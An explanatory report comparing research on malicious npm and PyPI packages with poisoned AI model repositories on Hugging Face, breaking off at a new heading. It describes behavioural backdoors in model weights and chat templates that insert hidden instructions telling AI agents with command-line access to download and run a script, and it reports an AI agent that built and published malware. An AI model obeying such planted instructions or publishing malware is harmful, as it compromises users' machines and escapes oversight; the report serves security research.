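# What research on malicious software packages predicts about poisoned AI model repositories

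## How do package registries and model hubs work, and where can an attacker get in?

A package registry is a public service from which developers install reusable software by name. The npm registry serves JavaScript, and the Python Package Index (PyPI) serves Python. Developers who need to parse dates or resize images seldom write that code themselves, because one command fetches a package that someone else has published. A model hub is a similar service for trained AI models. Users download by name the files they need to run a model on their own machines. Hugging Face is the largest hub; ModelScope and Ollama are others.

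Almost anyone can publish to a package registry or model hub, and people routinely run what they download from them. Attackers have exploited this on registries for about a decade, and researchers have measured how they do it. Attacks on model hubs are newer and less studied, so the research on registries may help predict them. How much it helps depends on how similar the two systems are.

Package registries and model hubs are now comparable in size. npm has over 3.57 million packages and about 7 billion downloads a week (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*). PyPI is smaller, with over 700,000 projects in January 2026 (Maria, 2026, *Dispatch from PyPI Land*), and figures in piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) imply about 737,000 in March. Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models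 with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). In July 2024 it had 752,269 models, while the next largest of the fifteen hubs compared in *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) had about 41,000.

Hugging Face is still an independent company. The chip maker Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy the hub for $12.93 billion, but the purchase has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the deal still needed regulatory clearance. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI.

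### A package, from upload to installation

To publish on npm, a developer opens an account, picks an unused name and uploads an archive of code. A small file in the archive lists the package's name, version number and dependencies, which are the other packages it needs to work. In larger projects, an automated build pipeline often assembles each release and sends it to the registry. Nobody at npm has to approve the release before it goes live.

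When a developer types an install command, the npm program looks up the package name, chooses a version that fits the request and downloads it. It then does the same for each dependency and for the dependencies of those, so a request for one package may install dozens. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the average npm package relies on 79 third-party packages.

A package may also include install scripts, which are commands that run during installation. Until July 2026, npm ran them automatically with the user's full privileges. Only 2.2% of packages have them, according to a figure cited by Guo and colleagues, but a single script deep in the dependency tree could run on every machine that installed a package above it. Since version 12, npm runs dependencies' scripts only if the developer allows them, according to *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026)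 by GitHub, which operates npm. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the developer reviews the waiting scripts and saves the approved ones in a list inside the project.

This closes the fastest route, but a package's ordinary code still runs once a program uses it, with access to files, the network and any passwords the machine keeps in its environment settings. Developers on older versions of npm don't have the new default. Python's installer, pip, unpacks a prebuilt package without running any of the publisher's code, but if the publisher offers only source code, pip runs the package's build script before installing it.

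### A model, from upload to use

A model repository is one model's folder on a hub. Most of its size comes from the weights, the often billions of learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The folder also contains a configuration file that describes the shape of the network, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the network processes, a chat template, a description for human readers and sometimes Python code. The publisher can replace any of these files later.

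A user typically gives the repository's name to a loading library such as Hugging Face's transformers. The library downloads the files, reads the configuration, builds an empty network of that shape and fills in the weights. These steps treat the model as data, but *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains why data is often not enough. Early networks used standard layers that a configuration file could describe in full. Newer designs contain components that the library doesn't include, so the publisher has to supply Python files, called custom model code, that specify what to do with the weights. If the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, the library imports these files, and they run with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known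 Chinese model, so using the setting is not a sign of carelessness.

Once the model is in memory, a small program called the chat template runs before every reply and turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives. Düzgün notes that programs written in C++ run the template in a restricted engine without Python, so the usual tricks for reaching the operating system fail there. A template can still add text to the conversation without the chat window showing it.

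Many people who run models at home download a single GGUF file instead. The format packs weights, settings and template together for programs such as llama.cpp. Often someone other than the laboratory that trained the model converted it to GGUF, usually shrinking it in the process, and published the result as a derivative model. The term covers any model made from another by fine-tuning (further training), merging or conversion. Some derivatives are made to remove a model's safeguards. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating this, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

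Derivatives are the closest thing a hub has to dependencies. The npm program fetches a dependency from that dependency's own publisher, so a repaired release can reach everyone who installs it afterwards. But a derivative contains an altered copy of its ancestor's weights, so repairing the ancestor doesn't repair the derivative.

### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can get in at the same six points for both packages and models: the name, the publisher's account, the build or conversion step, the hosting service, the file, and the code that loads it.

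An attacker can publish under a misleading name without breaking into anything. The best-known method on registries is typosquatting, in which the attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package. Another is dependency confusion, in which the attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's private one, and the company's own installer may fetch the wrong copy. Guo and colleagues cite a catalogue of 13 such mechanisms across 1,232 documented attacks. A model's name on Hugging Face includes the account that owns it, so nobody else can take the exact name of an existing model. But in one scenario that Siddiq and colleagues describe, an attacker copies a harmless model, changes its code and offers it from a new account as an improved version. Zhao and colleagues also warn that when a respected organisation gives up a name, an attacker can register it and exploit the trust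 that people still attach to it.

A trusted publisher's account is more valuable to an attacker because its packages or models already have users. GitHub reports that attacks on npm often start with phishing messages to package maintainers. Since June 2026, it has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. On a model hub, a leaked access token gives an attacker much the same access, and a verified badge or high download count then makes users more willing to enable trust_remote_code.

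Some attackers target the build system instead. GitHub describes pipelines that automatically ran code from an outsider's proposed change, which gave the outsider a way to reach the publishing credentials. One remedy, staged publishing, holds a new npm release until a person approves it with a second authentication factor, though maintainers have to opt in. The corresponding step for models is conversion. Whoever converts a model writes all its weights and its template to a new file, and could change either. A user who wants a small GGUF version therefore has to trust whoever converted it as well as the original laboratory.

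The hosting service is a target. AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. Siddiq and colleagues add mirrors, proxies and the cache on the user's own disk as targets. An attacker who alters a copy there reaches users even if the original repository is clean.

A package consists largely of code, so an attacker can put malicious instructions among the rest. Whether a model file can run code depends largely on its format. Pickle, an older format, can run code when a program reads the file, whereas safetensors holds only numbers and labels. A model file can also carry malware that does not run when the file is loaded. Düzgün found two GGUF models with a Windows trojan appended after the weights, in a part of the file that loaders ignore.

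Finally, custom model code is the closest parallel to an install script, and a harmless-looking configuration file can load it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a November 2026 case that the security company JFrog investigated. The configuration file pointed the loading library to the attacker's Python files. If the user had switched on trust_remote_code, those files ran before the library read any weights.

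### Two kinds of poison

Most of the attacks above deliver a code payload, which is a set of malicious instructions that runs on the victim's computer as an ordinary program. The payload may steal passwords or give the attacker remote control. The model is only a way to deliver this code, so it makes little difference whether the model works or even exists. In the JFrog case, one of the repositories contained no weights.

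A behavioural backdoor is a hidden tendency in a model's weights to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a phrase, a date or a particular context. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. For example, it might write sound code for most users but leave a security hole in code for anyone who mentions a certain company. The attack doesn't need to run a malicious program on anyone's computer. It harms whoever relies on the output, possibly a customer who has never heard of the model.

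Running an untrusted model on an isolated machine with no network connection greatly limits the damage a code payload can do, but it doesn't protect a person who acts on a bad answer from the model.

Poisoned chat templates combine features of behavioural backdoors and code payloads. In one set of models that Düzgün examined, a trigger phrase in the user's message caused the template to insert a false system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The trigger is typical of a behavioural backdoor and the script is a code payload, but the attack did not involve the weights, and anyone who opened the template could have read the instruction. The case also shows how agents make the two kinds of harm more alike, because when a model can issue commands, its bad output can become a running program without a person in between.

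### The two systems compared

Packages and models differ more in size on disk than in number of uploads. PyPI lists its total size as 43.6 terabytes, or roughly 60 megabytes per project including all releases. On Hugging Face, the 226,310 GGUF repositories alone hold 2.56 petabytes, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). That is about 11 gigabytes per repository, nearly two hundred times as much as a PyPI project, which makes a model hub more expensive to scan or archive.

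Neither PyPI nor Hugging Face has the staff to read every upload. PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, nearly eleven thousand a day (PyPI, 2025). According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, one full-time safety engineer handles its malware reports with a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters. Hugging Face relies on automated checks, which in 2024 consisted of an antivirus scan and an inspection of the program libraries that pickle files call on (Zhao et al., 2024).

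| | Package registries (npm, PyPI) | Model hubs (mainly Hugging Face) |
|---|---|---|
| What runs automatically | Install scripts in npm before version 12; build scripts when pip installs from source; the package's own code once a program uses it | Code inside pickle files on loading; the chat template before every reply; custom model code only if the user allows it |
| Readable source | Usually, though some publishers compress or compile their code | For custom model code and templates; the weights are numbers that no one can read as instructions |
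| Typical size | About 60 MB per PyPI project, all releases together | About 11 GB per GGUF repository |
| What links one item to another | Dependencies, which the installer fetches by name | Derivative models, which contain altered copies of their ancestors' weights |
| How users pin a version | An exact version number, with a file fingerprint in a lockfile; publishers cannot overwrite a released file | The identifier of one saved state of the repository; without it, the library takes the newest files |
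| Who reviews uploads | No one before publication; afterwards a small staff, volunteers and outside researchers | No person before publication; automated scans and outside researchers |

### What counts as a prediction

This report uses "predict" in a modest sense. It treats a regularity that researchers have measured on package registries as a forecast about model hubs, which evidence from hubs then supports or counts against. Such a forecast is not certain. It helps a great deal to know why the regularity holds on registries, because the cause may be missing on hubs.

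Guo and colleagues report that 80.3% of the malicious npm packages in their collection used no technique to evade detection, and they attribute this to the lack of a compulsory scan before publication. If they are right, malicious models on Hugging Face should be disguised more often, because Hugging Face scans uploads. If attackers instead skip disguise to save effort, malicious models should be about as undisguised as the npm packages. The 80.3% figure may overstate how much malware is undisguised, because the collection contains only packages that somebody caught, and the best-disguised malware is the least likely to be caught.

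## What has research on malicious packages established?

Registries usually delete malware once someone reports it, so researchers have to find surviving copies to study it. For *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), Ohm, Plate and colleagues took the names of malicious packages from vulnerability databases and security blogs, then searched outdated mirrors and internet archives for the files. They had 469 names and recovered the code for 174. Attackers had published these packages between November 2015 and November 2019 on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. The recovery rate ranged from 29% for npm to 90% for RubyGems, so the mix of packages in the collection depends on which copies survived as well as on what attackers did.

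Attackers used typosquatting in 61% of the packages, typically with a fake name one character away from the real one. They often targeted names containing "color", perhaps because the British spelling is a ready-made variant. The next most common method was to infect a package that already had users. Most packages (55%) were designed to steal data, such as login keys, and another 34% downloaded a further program from the attacker's server.

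Ohm and colleagues also compared the packages' code and found that 157 of the 174 fell into 21 clusters whose members shared malicious code or depended on one another. The largest cluster had 36 packages. The attacker published 11 of them within 15 minutes in July 2017 and the other 25 within half an hour two weeks later. If each cluster is one campaign, the 174 packages came from only about 38 independent campaigns, and the percentages above give the most weight to the attackers who uploaded the most packages.

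Other researchers searched the registries for malware that nobody had reported. Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, scanned over 1.3 million packages from the same three registries. They compared names and authors with those of popular packages and known malware, checked the code for suspicious paths (such as file contents flowing out to the network), and ran each package in an isolated container to record what it did. After checking the suspicious ones by hand, they reported 339 new malicious packages (291 on RubyGems), of which the registries removed 278. They then added 312 cases that others had reported. Typosquatting was the most common method in the combined set, followed by account takeover.

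The 61 packages that stayed up show that whether a package counts as malicious depends partly on policy. npm removed only 19 of the 41 packages reported to it. One that remained, rsa-compat, sent details of the user's system to its developer, and npm had no rule separating user tracking from theft. About three quarters of the "stealing" packages in the combined set took only less sensitive information, such as usernames and network addresses. Estimates of how common malware is on a registry depend on whether they count packages like these.

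### The possible routes

These early collections could include only attacks that someone had noticed. In *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) tried to list every way an attacker could get malicious code into other people's software. They reviewed 183 scientific works, along with blog posts and incident reports, and identified 107 attack vectors, compared with the 19 that Ohm and colleagues had listed. They supported the vectors with 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities.

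The result is an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the alternative ways of reaching it branching out below. It has three main branches:

- The attacker creates a new package and persuades people to use it.
- The attacker gives a package a name that people confuse with a legitimate one. Besides misspelling it, the attacker can reorder its words, add a suffix such as "dev", or include a trusted company's name.
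- The attacker subverts a legitimate package by tampering with its source code, its build or its distribution.

The third branch is by far the largest, because an attacker could get in through any person or system involved in a project. Name confusion has fewer variants but takes relatively little effort, since the attacker never has to tamper with the project being imitated.

Ladisa and colleagues tested the tree on 17 specialists. The specialists placed attacks in the intended branch 75% of the time without having seen the whole tree, and 12 of the 17 agreed that it was complete. Of 134 developers surveyed, 90% knew of malicious packages built from scratch, but only 64% knew that an attacker could insert code during a legitimate package's build. The tree leaves out malicious insiders and doesn't show how often attackers take each route.

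The specialists also rated 33 safeguards. Pinning exact versions, removing unused dependencies and protecting the source code branch from which a project makes its releases were among the most useful for their cost. Building every dependency from source was the least useful for its cost, and one specialist pointed out that it helps only if someone reads the source.

### Where the malicious code sits

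Of the malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues collected, 56% started their attack during installation, 43% when a program used the package and 1% when a developer ran the package's tests. No RubyGems package started its attack during installation, which the researchers attribute to Ruby's lack of install scripts. This looks like a natural experiment in which attackers without an install script turn to the next opportunity to run their code. The contrast isn't perfectly clean, though, because Ruby packages can run a build file during installation, and the one RubyGems example that the researchers examine in detail hides its code in such a file.

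Later studies of PyPI found that attackers favored installation even more strongly. In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) gathered 2,035 malicious packages and found more attacks at installation than at import (when a program loads the package) or afterwards. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called PyGuard on new PyPI packages from March to June 2024. It found 219 malicious packages that were missing from the main vulnerability databases, and PyPI confirmed and removed them all. Of these, 94.4% attacked at installation and 4.2% at import.

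PyGuard could be biased towards install-time attacks because it learned its patterns from known malware, but a hand count gives a similar result. In *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled the malicious statements in 370 packages drawn at random from a large archive of PyPI malware. Of the 2,962 suspicious features they marked, 86.0% were in setup.py, the file that pip runs when it builds a package from source.

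The preference makes sense for an attacker who relies on typing errors. A developer may notice the wrong name before writing code that uses the package, but by then the install script has run. On PyPI, the attacker can ensure that the script runs by offering no prebuilt version. About 95% of the downloads of PyGuard's 219 packages were source archives, which suggests that most of these attackers offered nothing else.

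The malicious code in a package is usually short. In the 2023 study by Guo and colleagues, it was always under 115 lines, and 43% of package files contained almost nothing else. The more complex behaviour was typically in a second program that the package downloaded when it ran. An inspector who reads only the files on the registry may therefore not see what the attack does.

Estimates of how many malicious packages are disguised vary widely. Ohm and colleagues found obfuscation in 49% of their packages, whereas the 2023 PyPI study found it in 7.87%. In the npm collection described earlier, about 20% used an evasion technique. The estimates probably differ partly because of definitions. Ohm and colleagues counted simple re-encoding of text and minification, a way of compressing code that many honest publishers use. These estimates therefore provide only a rough baseline for judging whether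 malicious models are unusually well hidden.

### From imitation to takeover

Most imitations reach few people. PyGuard's 219 packages had 39,420 downloads in total over three months, an average of about 180 each. Duan and colleagues looked at the other extreme, the four most downloaded packages that attackers had infected: event-stream, eslint-scope, bootstrap-sass and rest-client. Together they had 776 million downloads, or 3.46 billion including the packages that depended on them.

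These totals overstate the harm because they include downloads of clean versions and repeated downloads by automated systems. But even if only one in a thousand downloads of the four packages delivered malware to a victim, that would still be about twenty times the total downloads of all 219 imitations. Some imitations are also downloaded often. A PyPI package named "request", one letter short of the name of a very popular library, had over 6 million downloads before anyone reported it, according to the 2023 study by Guo and colleagues.

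The early takeovers took individual effort. The event-stream attacker asked the original developer for control of the package, which then had 1.5 million downloads a week, and got it. The attacker then added a dependency with an encrypted payload. The decryption key was the short description of one particular package, so the malware worked only inside that package. The eslint-scope attacker used a compromised account to publish a version that stole other developers' credentials.

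Attackers have also compromised packages through their build systems. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes how, in December 2024, attackers exploited a weakness in the automated release process of ultralytics, a widely used Python package for detecting objects in images, and put cryptocurrency-mining code in the official release. Attackers also continued to use typosquatting, which means giving a malicious package a name similar to a legitimate one's. In March 2024, PyPI temporarily suspended new uploads because someone was flooding it with such packages.

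So takeover has not replaced imitation, and none of these studies shows that takeover's share of malicious uploads has risen steadily. But in 2025 attackers automated it. Duan and colleagues had described the mechanism five years earlier, noting that many people who install packages also publish them, so malware on such a person's machine can infect the packages that person maintains.

### Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop

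A worm is malware that spreads by itself. Shai-Hulud, the first large worm to spread through developers' npm publishing credentials, appeared in September 2025, and another wave followed in November. A variant called Mini Shai-Hulud began in late April 2026 and reached 42 packages of the TanStack project in May, according to Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*. Another variant, ChainDrop, began on 4 August 2026.

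*Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the cycle that the worms share. An attacker uses one stolen credential to publish a poisoned release of a trusted package. On each machine that installs the release, the malware looks for more publishing credentials and uses any it finds to publish poisoned releases of other packages. The cycle then repeats without further action by the attacker.

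ChainDrop's first victim was the maintainer of keyv, a small storage library with around 127 million downloads a week. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the findings of the security company Aikido. The attacker took over the maintainer's GitHub account, added malicious files to the project's source code and immediately made a new release. The project's own release system built and published it, so the poisoned version had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The record was accurate because the release came from keyv's own repository.

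*Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes the next steps. A script that npm runs before installation downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to start the worm. The worm then searched more than 140 file locations and the memory of automated build machines for credentials to npm, PyPI and the main cloud services. If it found an npm token, it published infected releases of the packages under development on that machine. It also altered the settings of code editors and AI coding assistants so it could start again later.

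Reports of ChainDrop's size differ because the companies that tracked it produced different counts:

| Who counted | Packages | Malicious releases |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | More than 400 | Not given |
| StepSecurity | 444 | 2,212 |
| Aikido, as cited by CPO Magazine | At least 868 | More than 1,380 |
| Aikido, as cited by TechRadar | More than 1,300 | Not given |

The last row probably mislabels a count of versions as a count of packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* credits its figure to Aikido, but CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* gives a similar number from Aikido as a count of versions. Aikido and StepSecurity still disagree, because StepSecurity counted about half as many packages as Aikido but far more releases. Timing may explain some of the difference, since BTW Media describes StepSecurity's count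 as an evolving snapshot, but it can't explain why one count is lower and the other higher.

The two billion monthly installs in many headlines are the affected packages' normal traffic. They don't show how many people installed a poisoned version.

ChainDrop spread when npm's new default of blocking dependencies' install scripts was only a month old. The worm depended mainly on such a script, so it presumably spread because many developers and build machines still used older versions of npm. Attackers also have routes that don't need install scripts. Heaton (2026) warns in *The worm you catch by opening a file* that opening an infected project in the code editor VS Code can start ChainDrop. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported a takeover of the @asyncapi packages in which the payload arrived when a program imported the package. The timing alone doesn't prove that those attackers were avoiding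 npm's new default.

### Five regularities

No single study states the five regularities below. They are a synthesis of the measurements above, and each comes with its likely cause.

1. Most malicious uploads are cheap imitations from new accounts. Typosquatting was the leading method in the early collections and in PyGuard's results from 2024. The likely cause is cost, since an account is free and the attacker can publish the same code under dozens of names. The "new accounts" part is an inference, because these studies did not measure the age of accounts, but an imitator has no need for anyone else's. A worm can also reverse the ranking for a time. By StepSecurity's count, ChainDrop produced nearly eight times as many malicious releases as PyGuard found in three months.

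2. The payload sits at the earliest point that runs automatically. This is the best-supported of the five, because researchers found it with different methods and in different years. The cause is that every later step loses some victims. If a registry closes the earliest point, attackers can be expected to move to the next one, as the RubyGems packages suggest.

3. The widest damage comes through trusted publishers. Their packages already have users, many of whom install updates without looking at them. The evidence is strong on reach and weak on harm, because download counts are only a rough substitute for a count of victims.

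4. Scanners face rare targets and adapting attackers. Duan and colleagues found about one new malicious package for every 3,900 they scanned. PyGuard found one in 38, but it looked only at new uploads, before anyone had weeded them out. Even at the higher rate, harmless packages far outnumber malicious ones, so a scanner that is seldom wrong can still raise many false alarms. Attackers also revise their work. The 2023 PyPI study found 18 packages whose malicious code changed from version to version, and later versions of one of them escaped detection by security tools.

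5. Removing a listing does not remove the copies. Mirrors copy new packages from a registry but don't always copy its deletions, and Guo and colleagues found more than 4,500 malicious packages still on PyPI mirrors. Ohm and colleagues could build their collection only because such copies exist. Installed packages also stay on users' machines, and credentials that a package has stolen remain useful to the attacker until their owner replaces them.

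## Do the same attack patterns appear on model hubs?

Two of the five regularities concern who publishes malware and under what name. Most malicious packages are low-effort imitations, and the widest damage comes through trusted publishers. Attacks on Hugging Face support the first regularity well. The second is harder to test because the attackers in the best-documented cases used their own accounts.

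### How common malicious models are

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called MalHug and ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracted code from model files, searched it for risky operations and traced suspicious data flows, such as a user's login name being sent to a remote server. The researchers then read the suspicious code by hand. Among 705,991 models, they found 91 malicious ones, published between March 2022 and June 2024. They also found nine malicious scripts in datasets, including one that stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser.

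The 91 models amount to about one in 7,800 repositories, or one in 6,300 excluding the 133,058 repositories that contained no model. Duan and colleagues found one new malicious package in every 3,900, so the two rates are of the same order of magnitude. Neither rate includes malware removed before the researchers looked.

Some of the 91 were harmless demonstrations by security researchers, and others are hard to classify. An account named star23 published ten models that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone else run commands on the victim's computer. They were labeled as being for research, with a warning not to download them, but they did connect to outside servers, and the code in one resembled that of an earlier malicious model from another account. JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face but, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, acknowledged that other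 researchers might have uploaded them.

Package registries contain such tests too. OSV's *MAL-2024-10727* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a PyPI package called huggingface-hubs that reported the user's name and computer to its author. The entry lists the package as probably part of a security test. Counts of malicious packages and malicious models therefore both depend on whether they include researchers' uploads.

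Düzgün found five malicious models in the scan of 3,273,389 repositories on 26 November 2026. This rate is not directly comparable with MalHug's 2024 rate, which was more than eighty times higher, because the two searches looked for different things. MalHug looked for code in pickle files and in Keras files, which can include custom code. Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as safe because they knew of no way to make it run injected code. Düzgün looked for poisoned chat templates and for programs hidden in GGUF files. MalHug would have missed all five of the models Düzgün found. Of the 91 models MalHug found, 76 were pickle files, which Düzgün's GGUF tool was not designed to inspect.

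Düzgün's attack could occur only in GGUF repositories, so the five should also be compared with the number of those rather than with the larger total. Faisal puts that number at 226,310, which makes the five about one in 45,000. Düzgün's scan covers only one date, and Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories belonging to another attacker two days earlier. Neither study shows how many malicious models of all kinds the hub holds today.

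Some much larger figures describe a different abuse, in which attackers use Hugging Face as a free and reputable web host. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages for demonstrating AI apps, to advertise fake cheats for computer games. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender found attackers using the hub to store and distribute Android malware. These uploads don't endanger people who download models, so they don't belong in a count of poisoned models.

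### Fake versions of well-known models

Name squatting appeared later on model hubs than on package registries. On registries it goes back at least to 2016, when Nikolai Tschacher, then a student, uploaded packages with misspelled names as an experiment. More than 17,000 machines ran the code, half of them with administrator rights, according to *typosquatting in package managers* (2025). *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) reported no known typosquatting incidents on Hugging Face but expected the problem to spread there from packages.

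By 2025, a group of Chinese researchers had compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded. They identified 1,574 possible squatters, of which 10.4% (about 164) had suspicious or harmful features. They also found 625 datasets with names close to popular ones, and estimated from a sample that 42.2% were deliberate impersonations. Among 127,011 organisation accounts, 302 had squatting names, and 4.8% of those (about 14) were openly malicious.

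Roughly nine in ten of the lookalike models showed no sign of harm, probably because legitimate derivative models keep most of the original model's name and add a size, version or format. A small change to a popular name is a warning sign on a package registry, but on a model hub it is often just a description, so a detector that relies on spelling will flag many harmless models. *I see models being a whole other thing* adds that such detectors will miss some attacks because they ignore what a name means. A fake can have an ordinary name that misdescribes the model, so the researchers suggest checking whether a model's name matches its actual architecture.

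The best-known fake of 2026 used the real model's name rather than a misspelling of it. OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter, and an account named Open-OSS published a repository under the same model name. The security company HiddenLayer found the malicious repository on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including its link to the genuine documentation, but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

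The fake became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Some of them also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six more fakes on 24 April. These fakes contained nearly the same script and fetched their commands from the same address.

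HiddenLayer also found a possible link between this campaign and an attack on the npm package registry. A server used in the campaign had earlier distributed a program that contacted the same control server as malware from a typosquatted npm package. Shared servers only suggest a common operator, since criminals rent and resell them. If the link is real, at least one group has carried its methods from a package registry to a model hub.

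### Cryptocurrency miners sold as Qwen2

In September 2026 another attacker began to publish fakes of Qwen2, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. Antipov (2026) summarises its findings in Russian in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*. The attacker disguised the repositories as small test models and targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics processors. If the user had enabled trust_remote_code, the attacker's program started before the model loaded. It mined cryptocurrency under the name of an ordinary system process and removed any competing miners it found. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

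Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The most popular fake, qwen2-tiny, contained no model and had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. The campaign's total was a little over 32,000, so the other 30 repositories averaged roughly 120 downloads each. PyGuard's malicious PyPI packages averaged about 180. On both the model hubs and PyPI, most imitations got few downloads and an occasional one got far more.

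Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently in one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. This is better evidence of real victims than the download count, which Pluto warns does not measure how many servers were infected.

The other three cases from 2026 were smaller. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository with a 10-kilobyte malicious file in place of the weights. ThreatRoundup reports that in November JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake Llama and Mistral models from a new account. Düzgün's five GGUF models appeared two days later.

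| When found | What the fakes claimed to be | Malicious models | Downloads | What they delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | A Qwen2 model | 1 | 108 | Remote control |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Privacy Filter and six other models | 7 | About 244,000 for the main one, probably inflated | A program that steals passwords |
| October 2026 | Small Qwen2 models | 31 | Over 32,000 | A cryptocurrency miner, sometimes with remote control |
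| 24 November 2026 | Llama and Mistral models | 2 | No known victims | Theft of credentials |
| 26 November 2026 | "Uncensored" models | 5 | 2,428 | A Windows trojan, or hidden orders to AI agents |

Only about six operators published the 46 malicious models in the table, if the two accounts in the May case belong to the same operator. Ohm and colleagues found the same clustering in packages. It also appears on ClawHub, a newer kind of registry that hosts add-ons for the OpenClaw AI agent. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that 13 accounts published 575 malicious add-ons there.

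These cases support the first regularity fairly well. The fakes took little work, several contained no weights, and the attackers replaced lost accounts quickly. The November agent strengthens the argument that these attacks take little effort. Five hours after its first model, the same account had a new name and a second model. However, the table lists only attacks that somebody noticed, and crude imitations are easier to notice than careful ones.

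Attackers do attract victims differently on model hubs. Typosquatting works on package registries because developers sometimes mistype package names. People seem more likely to find a model through a search page, a trending list or a link, which would explain why the Open-OSS attacker faked popularity and spelled the model's name correctly. An imitator on a hub can therefore try to use fake popularity to attract the kind of audience that npm attackers get by taking over a popular package.

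Düzgün's models suggest another way to win users. All five were offered as models without safeguards, which the original laboratories generally don't supply. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports 1,488 and 458 downloads for the two from an account called Mir2k, and 482 in total for the other three. A cautious user can compare a fake Privacy Filter with OpenAI's own release, but someone looking for an uncensored Qwen has no official version to check against. They have to choose among thousands of modified models, whose publishers may be anonymous for lawful reasons.

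### What the naming rules allow

*TypoSmart* (2025), a study of name squatting across registries, distinguishes PyPI's one-part names, such as requests, from Hugging Face's two-part names, which give the owner and the model. npm allows both kinds. With two-part names, anyone can still reuse a model's name under a different owner, as Open-OSS did, so the user has to know which owner is genuine.

That makes the owner's name important, and Hugging Face gives names to whoever registers them first. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes people registering organisation names that resemble a known company's, or match it exactly if the company hasn't registered its own. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), by a researcher who used malicious models in authorised security tests, identifies the way organisations work on Hugging Face as the main reason such attacks were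 practical. The researcher worried more about an interface that led engineers to trust the wrong owner than about unread malicious files in a huge collection.

Hugging Face can verify organisations, and a verified badge addresses this problem for users who look for it. But *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined the hub's protections, including verification, user permissions and the option to request a specific saved version of a model, and found them incomplete or little used. That finding is three years old, but the 2026 fakes show that an unverified account can still attract a large audience, or at least appear to have one.

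AI assistants create a further risk with both kinds of name because they sometimes invent names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) shows that an attacker can predict some of these inventions by asking several AI models the same question many times and ranking the wrong answers by how often they recur. The attacker could then register a likely name and wait for an assistant to produce it. The experiments used software repositories, but an invented owner on a model hub would be just as easy to register.

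### Taking over an abandoned name

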